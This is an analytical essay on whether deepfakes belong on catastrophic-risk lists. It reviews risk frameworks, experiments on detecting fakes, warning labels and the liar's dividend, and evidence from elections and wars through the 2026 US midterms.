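A list of catastrophic risks is supposed to help people decide what to work on first. On the rubric of Saeri and colleagues, most of the risks the panel rated already have a substantial chance of becoming catastrophic, so the label doesn't narrow the choice much. A wider list would also spread limited staff more thinly. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European safety chapter asked for the responsible unit to grow to 100 people, which, divided equally, would be 25 people for each of four risks or five for each of 20. A longer list might justify a larger budget, as supporters of widening can argue, but the chairs had to plead for staff even with a short one.

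OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* limits its priority risks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Deepfakes meet some of these conditions, depending on how they are used. Fraud with a cloned voice is plausible and fairly measurable, but impersonation is an old crime and a bank can sometimes recover the money. A sexual image may be irremediable for the person in it, since nobody can retrieve every copy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thinks OpenAI left out persuasion because it considers the dangers "mundane and reversible", and doubts that they will stay that way. If Mowshowitz is right, a list based on today's harms could leave developers unprepared for worse ones.

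The philosopher Huw Price (2024) offers a different rule in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. The illustrative chain from a deepfake to nuclear war came to about 1 in 11,000 per crisis, which is about 900 times Price's limit. The inputs were invented and a nuclear war might well leave survivors, but the gap is so large that even a big correction would leave a risk worth attention.

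However, that reasoning applies only to a fake that misleads a leader during a nuclear crisis, and does not make fake celebrity advertisements more urgent. It is also possible to construct a chain of events from almost any social problem to nuclear war. Price acknowledges that tiny probabilities of huge disasters could be used to forbid nearly everything, and relies on experts' judgement to keep the rule reasonable.

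Methods designed for rare disasters also work poorly on frequent harms. Before releasing a language model, a developer can test whether it gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and withhold it if it does. Testing whether a voice-cloning program can copy voices would be pointless, because that is its purpose. Incident reports are useful when there are a few serious incidents a year, but an emergency office that received one for every scam call would soon stop reading them. However, people can learn from frequent harms by trial and error. Banks can try a new check on large transfers, count the losses and change the check, but nobody can do this with an engineered pandemic.

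A harm can be serious without being catastrophic. A single ordinary murder does not meet any of the definitions compared earlier, yet every country treats murder as one of the gravest crimes. Victims of sexual deepfakes need criminal law, quick removal of the images and compensation, and a country can provide all three without defining catastrophic risk.

Freedom of speech is another reason for caution. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions choose between kinds of error. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Democracies usually handle speech more like the court, and calling false content catastrophic would push them towards the emergency room's approach of accepting many false alarms.

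Suppose people post 10 million political images a day, of which 10,000 are harmful fakes. A filter that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 9,000 fakes and nearly 100,000 legitimate images, including satire and genuine evidence of wrongdoing. That might be acceptable if each missed fake could start a war. It would be a terrible bargain if people forgot most of the fakes within a day. (These figures are also invented.)

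Vague categories make such overreach easier. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the third draft, objects that developers would decide what "harmful" and "manipulation" mean, although their commercial interests may conflict with public health. It also says there was no convincing evidence that the performance of the best models played a major role in misinformation on online platforms. Hugging Face hosts openly available models and has an interest in lighter rules, but its point about definitions still holds. A bioweapon is much easier to define than manipulation, which can be hard to distinguish from advertising and ordinary campaigning.

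### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some people want to widen the label because they think the narrow definition distracts from existing victims. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that fear of catastrophe can support costly licensing and compliance rules, which favour large laboratories over smaller competitors. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, warns against letting predictions of apocalypse distract from immediate concerns, but says that a civilisation should be able to tackle more than one problem at a time.

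Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant saw either nothing or five news headlines with opening text on a single theme, which was existential risks, immediate harms, or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged, among other things, whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

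Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it also made people rate AI as more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, where participants rated every outcome, they considered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

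In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the many hypotheses tested, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop was probably due to chance, although a small effect remains possible.

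The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, since even the group that saw no headlines had lived through the coverage in 2023. The experiments also used separate rating scales, so a person could become more worried about everything at once. But a parliament's sitting days and a foundation's budget are fixed, so more for one problem can mean less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

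Swoboda and colleagues set out the claim about institutions as an argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, company messages about the future, and laws aimed at future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harms of current AI. They find little evidence that such talk caused any of the four. The success of ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

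This is a reasonable rebuttal of the strong claim, though one co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that attention to deepfakes has grown since 2023, but less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, for example between cleaning biased training data and working on more advanced systems.

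In the European dispute, loss of control stayed compulsory while sexual abuse became optional. Pressure to reduce the burden on companies explains this change at least as well as the idea that fear of extinction distracted the drafters. They gave a legal reason for it, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant in the drafting process described a need to lighten requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

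A more frightening label also seems unlikely to increase public support for action against deepfakes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mainly for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners against deepfakes can already point to harm of this kind.

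### A risk factor with its own policy

A middle position treats deepfakes as a serious harm in themselves and also as a risk factor for catastrophes with other immediate causes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed this kind of link for near-term AI in general, because researchers on existential risk rarely discussed how existing systems might affect the dangers they studied. Ntow's "multiplier" is much the same idea, and it supports the middle position better than it supports calling deepfakes catastrophic.

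Responsibility for each harm would go to those who can prevent it. Police, courts and online platforms would deal with sexual abuse, and banks with most impersonation fraud. The military officers who run nuclear warning systems would plan for a convincing fake during a crisis, and central banks for one during a bank run. Frontier developers would test whether their models could manipulate whole populations, since that may require capabilities that only those models have.

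The danger is that nobody will take responsibility for a risk factor. Ntow observes that media law, cybersecurity, financial regulation and AI governance already operate separately, and that criminals exploit the gaps. Dividing the work could widen those gaps unless the agencies share detection tools and threat information, as Ntow recommends. The term "risk factor" can also become as loose as "catastrophic", because poverty, corruption and partisan hatred all make disasters harder to handle. Anyone seeking money from a budget for preventing catastrophes should therefore have to estimate how much their proposal would lower the chance of a particular disaster. A rule requiring leaders to verify recordings before acting on them might do well on this test even if it didn't reduce the number of fakes.

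## What controlled experiments show about deception, persuasion and trust

Almost every way a deepfake could lead to disaster depends on someone misjudging a recording, either by believing a fake or by doubting a genuine one. Researchers test these judgements by randomly assigning people to see different material and comparing their answers. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the sessions are short (often under 15 minutes) and participants lose nothing by being wrong.

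### How well people recognise fakes

People do only slightly better than guessing at telling recent AI video from real video. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 973 American adults watched 18 short, silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real, and the rest came from the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%.

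Participants had predicted a score of about 62%, so on average they knew how hard the task was. But they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgements were also more willing to share the clips, although this is only a correlation.

How accurately people spot fake videos depends heavily on how the videos were made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 36 silent clips. Viewers caught 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated entirely from a written description. The second figure comes from six clips, so it may not hold for text-generated videos in general. Viewers recognised genuine footage of natural scenery as real only 48% of the time.

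In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants answered "real" for 64% of the genuine clips and about 43% of the AI clips, which is slightly more than half the time overall. These averages suggest a slight bias towards answering "real", although the researchers conclude that people were biased towards assuming a clip was synthetic.

Fake voices may be even harder to detect than fake video, and they matter more for fraud and false orders. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial, and reported below-chance detection of fully synthetic speech. However, they scored each fifth of a second separately, so a listener who correctly suspected a ten-second clip but flagged it only once would have been counted as missing most of it. The result therefore isn't comparable with the 62.5% for video, and it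 doesn't show that people would usually accept a cloned voice as real.

Most of these tests probably overstate how well people spot deepfakes, because participants know they are looking for fakes. Knowing about the technology may not help much. In Utah Valley University's *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), people who called themselves extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than people who were not at all familiar (41% and 42% correct).

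The hypothetical chain from a deepfake to nuclear war assumed a 20% chance that a leader would initially believe the fake, or 40% on more pessimistic guesses. The video experiments suggest a figure close to 40% for a viewer who sees only the clip. A president would also have sensors and advisers, which none of these experiments included.

### How well software does outside the laboratory

Detection software often does well on fakes that researchers made to test it. *Fit for Purpose?*, by Lin, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University (2025), instead used 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly in American politics, and that people outside the team had checked for authenticity. The team ran the commercial tools in September 2025.

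Their most informative measure is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine item. Guessing would score 50%.

| Type of detector | Best score on images | Best score on videos |
|---|---|---|
| Academic (12 tested) | 75% | 74% |
| Developed under a US government programme (3) | 57% | 66% |
| Commercial (9 for images, 3 for videos) | 96% | 78% |
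| General-purpose AI models (10) | 97% | 85% |

Simple accuracy figures are misleading because most of the collection was fake. A program that labeled everything fake would be right about 86% of the time on images and 82% on videos. All three commercial video tools were less accurate than that. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98%, yet four of the commercial image tools scored below 65%.

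Lin and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to training data. Laboratory collections contain many clear, front-facing faces, while political fakes may show a crowd or a burning flag, and social media platforms compress them. Research on detecting wholly synthetic media has also focused on images, with 98% of the papers found by the *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* dealing with images and only 2% with video. People may still have an advantage over algorithms with video. In *Is this real?*, participants beat a detection algorithm on deepfake videos but struggled with images.

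The best AI models did very well, and GPT-5 scored highest on both images and videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that the paid models benefit from searching the web. If so, some of their success may come from finding published fact-checks, which wouldn't exist in the first ten minutes of a crisis. Both AI models and deepfake generators have improved since these tests, so the 2025 scores don't show whether detection is now more or less reliable.

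### Whether video deceives more than text

Failing to spot a fake matters more if fake footage is unusually convincing. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports an autumn 2020 experiment that tested this on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed, which for some included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a recent presidential candidate, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text.

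The video and the text each deceived 42% of the people shown them, and the audio deceived 44%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The differences were not statistically significant. The video also did little more damage to opinions of Warren than the other formats or an ordinary attack ad did.

In a second task, the same people had to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Plausible fakes were much harder to spot. Only 21% identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about tax, while 89% identified one in which Donald Trump resigned. This suggests that a dull but consequential fake, such as a routine-sounding order, might deceive more people than a sensational one meant to start a panic.

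Later experiments have produced mixed results on whether fake video is more effective than fake text. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 participants in which fake videos of sex, corruption or prejudice scandals damaged reputations, but text-only fakes did not. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested home-made deepfakes on 443 people. The fakes planted false memories of political scandals and in some cases cut stated willingness to vote for the target by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text.

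The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. A viewer can reject a clip as fake and still think less of the person in it, so a video might be no more believable than text and still do more harm to that person's reputation. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler similarly criticize studies that measure only whether people find a clip credible.

The American result from 2020 fits the objection that falsehoods were already easy to produce before AI. It is less relevant to impersonation. A written sentence about a scandal may persuade people as well as a video of it, but an email from an unknown address is a poor substitute for the voice of a daughter or a commanding officer. These experiments did not compare the two.

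### Whether a warning cancels the effect

Many laws and platforms rely on labelling deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a deepfake video still influences people who have been told it is fake. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and ran three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants.

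In the second and most complete experiment, Americans watched a minute of apparently secret filming in which a fictional official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's unaltered performance, others saw a version with a different actor's face swapped in, and a comparison group saw the unaltered film with noise over the incriminating words. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The comparison group averaged −0.29, close to "impossible to say".

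| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, genuine film |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect, measured against the comparison group. The rest persisted even among people who accepted the warning. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still cited what Carter said in it as a reason for thinking him guilty. In the third experiment, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, the figure was 15 of 30.

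The result doesn't show that knowing a video is fake hardly matters, because it has other possible explanations. The researchers grouped "maybe" with "probably" and "definitely" when coding people's answers, so some of those who "knew" may only have leaned towards thinking the video fake, and could reasonably have given it some weight. The fake video was also part of a fictional story, and some participants may have judged Carter by what happened in the story, just as cinema audiences still consider a character a murderer when they know the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion.

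A larger follow-up reached much the same result. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. The deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing a local politician of a hit-and-run. Warnings reduced ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those given by people who had seen no video. Even when a warning was combined with an introduction that described the witness as a convicted fraudster, the two removed only about half of the video's effect.

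This design is also weak because the comparison group never heard the accusation. Some of the remaining effect may come from naming a suspect at all, which a written rumour could also do. The warning also described the content as "likely to be false", which leaves open the possibility that it was true. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people hold on to the accusation because the warning gives them no other explanation of the crash. If that's right, a denial would work better if it also explained what really happened.

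Outside these fictional cases, Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a study in which support for politicians fell even though viewers suspected the footage, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Dan found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. The two findings are compatible, and together with the warning experiments they are good evidence that labels reduce the harm but do not remove it. It is much less certain how much harm remains in ordinary life, where a label is small and easy to miss.

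### Whether liars benefit

When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told people that the genuine film was a deepfake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. The general warning lowered it to 1.49 without making people noticeably more likely to call the film fake. Careless labelling could therefore help the guilty, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings.

Politicians can try to get the same result by making the false claim themselves. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) builds on five experiments in which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this liar's dividend with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. They then saw an invented response, which might blame misinformation in general or accuse political opponents of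 a smear.

After a written report, such claims raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) In the first experiment, the share of people opposed to the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The claims worked much less well after a video. In February 2021, neither kind of claim helped. In November 2022, accusing opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to general uncertainty still did not help.

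Over those 21 months, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Greater awareness could explain why denial had begun to work against video, but the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high.

Grohmann and colleagues found a much larger dividend for video in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. The politician then either apologised or falsely called the video a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

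Comparing the lie with an apology exaggerates the benefit of lying, because the apology admits drunkenness at work. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the video was fake accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, and most of the rest probably came from the admission itself. The participants also had no prior loyalty to either politician, so the results are useful for understanding undecided viewers but a poor guide to how voters treat their own party.

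These results bear on the hypothetical voter who loses confidence in a recording of a minister taking bribes as convincing fakes become common. The American experiments suggest that enough people react this way to matter when the evidence is written, but that few did so for video in 2021. Partisanship explains some of the doubt. In the detection task of Barari and colleagues, 50% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats accepted real leaked footage of Barack Obama as authentic. The American experiments should be repeated, because the public has since had several more years of practice at doubting video.

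Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that one false claim significantly lowered trust in the media. In the German experiment, people who thought the genuine video was fake did trust the media less, but that distrust may have come first.

### Fabricated footage compared with argument

In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with the models shifted people's opinions more than a short written message did. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, and instructing it how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

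None of the experiments described here compared a chatbot with a deepfake. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political positions, whereas deepfake researchers mostly ask about one person's guilt or reputation, so percentages from the two should not be compared. A reasonable reading is that conversation works better for changing what people think about a policy, and that fabricated footage is useful for making them believe a particular event happened. This supports treating mass persuasion as a separate danger from deepfakes.

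### What a single session cannot settle

The argument about slow erosion concerns years of exposure, and an effect that builds up slowly can be too small to detect in a single session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each. For a difference of 0.4, that is 100 people per group, which is what Grohmann and colleagues planned for. If a month of encountering deepfakes lowered trust in genuine recordings by 0.02 standard deviations, detecting the change after one month would take 40,000 people per group. If trust kept falling at that rate for a year, the difference would reach 0.24, and about 280 people per group would be enough.

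The monthly figure is invented, and the losses might not accumulate. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* followed up 300 people and found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories once the deception had been explained to them. But repetition tends to make a claim seem truer, and few people outside a laboratory get a careful explanation afterwards.

A better test would follow the same people for a year or more and regularly ask them to judge new recordings, both genuine and fake. Asking only whether they "trust the media" would mix the effect of deepfakes with reactions to political events. Finding a comparison group is harder, because everyone already knows deepfakes exist. A platform could partly solve this by labeling or removing fakes in randomly chosen regions first, then comparing how readily people there and people elsewhere accept authentic evidence. If distrust spread between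 regions, though, the comparison would understate the effect.

Studying panic in a crisis needs a different design. Researchers could run exercises with serving officers and officials, insert a fake into some exercises at random, and vary both the time for a decision and whether the sensor data contradicts the recording. They would record whether each team checked the source, raised its alert level or ordered an attack. This would replace some of the guesses in the middle of the nuclear chain with rough data. If none of 30 teams acted on the fake, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. Players who know the exercise isn't real may also be calmer or more reckless than they would be in a war.

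Bank runs are easier to study because participants can have real money at stake. They could hold it in a simulated bank that fails if too many of them withdraw, then hear a fake recording of its chief executive admitting insolvency. Researchers could tell some groups publicly that the recording is fake and tell members of other groups privately. Comparing the groups would show whether people withdraw because they believe the recording or because they expect others to withdraw.

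## What has been observed in elections and wars

Before the elections of 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and many newspapers expected deepfakes to disrupt voting. Dozens of countries then voted, and nobody has traced a national result to a deepfake. In the year's most drastic electoral disruption, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after allegations of coordinated promotion on TikTok rather than fabricated recordings.

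### What people counted in 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined all 78 uses of AI that *Wired* had recorded in the 2024 elections worldwide. They report in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Another four were financial scams that used a politician's face, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

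Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, using actors or photo editors. Every estimate was a few hundred dollars or less. AI would therefore save a campaign little on a single fake. It would save a lot on 1,000 fakes at $300 each, but whoever made them would still have to find an audience.

Cheap fakes were much more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project found them seven times as often as AI-made content in misinformation about the American election. The ratio was about ten to one at an Indian fact-checking organisation and more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. One Indian cheap fake cut the word "not" from a sentence so that Rahul Gandhi, an opposition leader, seemed to predict his opponent's victory. These ratios compare numbers of items, so they could understate the importance of a few widely watched deepfakes.

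Other counts were also low. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content on politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its partner fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign, and 11 in the French and European Parliament campaigns combined. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results, according to Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. In the United States, two of the biggest false stories of the final weeks were about immigrants eating pets and disaster relief after two hurricanes. Bruce Schneier says in PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* that AI did not drive the spread of either.

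The trackers missed a great deal. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes four databases that each held fewer than 100 examples within a few months of the American election. A Purdue University team that also collected ordinary users' posts found just under 500, going back to 2017. The Brookings researchers considered even that number far from representative of the true scale.

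Kapoor and Narayanan, like Simon and colleagues, attribute campaigns' limited use of deepfakes to saturated demand, which better generators would not change. Concern for their reputations also held campaigns back. In The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024), based on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven American campaigns, three of the companies said that campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that consultants and influencers made their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational harm. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party had an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorse its candidates. If fear of embarrassment was the main restraint, it could disappear as soon as a few campaigns used deepfakes without damaging their reputations.

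### Fakes released just before a vote

A recording that appears just before an election leaves little time to correct it. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the election. Both said the clip was fake, but a ban on campaigning in the last 48 hours made it harder to respond. Progressive Slovakia won about 18% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won about 23%.

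For the clip alone to account for that gap, it would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or drive away roughly a fifth of Progressive Slovakia's would-be voters. Either effect seems implausibly large for one disputed recording. But in a race decided by half a percentage point, switching one voter in 400 would be enough to erase the winner's lead.

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake television news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Supporters who believed it would have had no reason to vote for her. Connolly denounced the video and won with 63% of first-preference votes. She had a large lead in the polls, so her victory doesn't show how many people the video kept from voting.

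The best-known American case was a phone call in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine over the call. No similar call followed during the campaign, perhaps partly because the fine was so large.

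### The American midterms of 2026

American campaigns spent far more on AI ads in the November 2026 midterms than in the 2024 election cycle, when the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of such spending. For 2026, the project looked for AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff check for AI visuals. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) records growth from 33 ads costing about $20 million in May to 164 costing just under $80 million in early September. By late October the project had found 220 ads costing more than $137 million, according to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the total after the vote and reports that 90% of the ads came from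 Republican-affiliated groups.

This is a large increase from almost nothing, but Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports an estimate of more than $10 billion for all campaign advertising, so the AI ads accounted for less than 2%. The project's total includes ads that used AI only to enhance their pictures. However, Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* says that the project's staff catch obvious deepfakes, such as one showing Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back, but miss subtler uses of AI.

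Many of the ads mixed truth with invention. The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran an ad showing his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis. The scene was fake but quoted remarks Talarico had made, and a notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. Another ad showed the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff receiving beauty treatments and carried no notice. Only 27% of the ads in the October count had a notice. In September, ads without a notice made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so the more expensive ads were less likely to have one.

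Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*. This is weak evidence that the ads failed, since Republicans might have lost by more without them. New York University's Center on Tech Policy judged before the vote that such material was probably better at raising money and mobilising supporters than at changing people's choice of candidate. Two weeks after the election, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still described AI's effectiveness as an open question.

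The rumours of election fraud that Open Measures followed could spread without fabricated footage. Thousands of accounts pointed to real power cuts and faulty machines, then to vote totals that they called statistically implausible. The rumours faded after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results, and regained little momentum when he later cast doubt on voting machines. His initial acceptance may have mattered more to public order than the quality of anyone's evidence.

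Foreign governments also continued to use AI, though not always for deepfakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. Small and medium-sized outlets around the world published some of them. This partly answers the argument that AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce but no easier to distribute, because convincing articles and reporter profiles gave the operation access to the outlets' audiences.

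### Fakes in wartime

In March 2022, hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. The fake was crude, and Zelensky quickly released a genuine video to refute it. By 2025, wartime fakes were more convincing and reached many more people. In May, while India and Pakistan were exchanging strikes, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian media repeated the claim. During the war between Israel and Iran the following month, AI videos showed invented destruction in Israeli cities. BBC journalists found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views in total.

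Old footage and video-game clips also circulated as scenes from these wars. View counts are a poor measure of belief, because one person can account for several views and may stop watching after a few seconds. There is no public evidence that any of these fakes changed a military decision.

Sudan's civil war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) found that most disinformation in the war consisted of false text or genuine material taken out of context. AI fakes were few, but some reached large audiences. One was a fake recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. Its creator made it as satire or to raise awareness of deepfakes, but other people and national television shared it as authentic.

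Mohamed collected the most-liked comments under posts on X and labelled each by whether its writer trusted the post. In one post, from March 2024, the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared a fake recording of al-Burhan and said it showed the general ordering attacks on civilians. Of 106 comments on this post, 82% expressed distrust and 9% expressed trust.

Those figures overstate how well the public resisted the fake. Mohamed labelled attitudes to the whole post, so people who accepted the recording but objected to Gould's caption counted as distrustful. One of them argued that the army might as well use the buildings mentioned in the recording, since the RSF would bomb them anyway. The published percentages imply that 24 comments accepted the recording or at least did not dispute it. With the 10 trusting comments, that makes 34, so as many as a third of the commenters may have taken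 the fake for real. Only about 15 comments mentioned AI or said that the recording was fabricated. Most critics objected to Gould himself or to the story.

Mohamed concludes that political loyalty protected people from this fake more than any skill at detecting it. That seems right for these commenters, so they might have been much more likely to believe a fake from a source they liked. But people who comment are probably more political than those who only read, and the published results cover just two posts. They don't include reactions to a genuine recording shared by an equally unpopular source, so it is unclear whether commenters distrusted the fake any more than they would have distrusted real evidence.

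### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The second post came from Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, who said in July 2023 that a leaked recording of him and others discussing the 2018 revolution and well-known politicians was AI-generated. Investigations found it authentic. His attempt to claim a liar's dividend failed with commenters, as 91% of the 105 comments rejected his denial and only two accepted it. Many people argued that AI could not yet imitate several people interrupting one another and sharing private jokes, and one said that Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to fake.

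A larger and more successful case concerned Hemedti. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that he was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated or showed a twin or a robot. Prominent politicians repeated the claim that he was dead. Mohamed cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, which included 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumour. About 53% of them believed the video was real, while the other 47% doubted it or were unsure.

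Ardol was asking people to excuse a politician whom many already disliked, whereas many people wanted the rumour about Hemedti to be true. Of the 557 people who answered another question in the survey, a third said that news of his death had made them happy. In both cases people mostly seem to have believed what suited them. This supports the view that a liar's dividend depends on existing loyalties, although the Hemedti case shows that the resulting doubt can spread well beyond committed partisans.

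Both cases also came before the earliest deepfake that Mohamed lists from the war, which dates from October 2023. People learned to dismiss recordings as AI before they had come across many AI recordings, so limiting the number of deepfakes might do little to reduce false denials.

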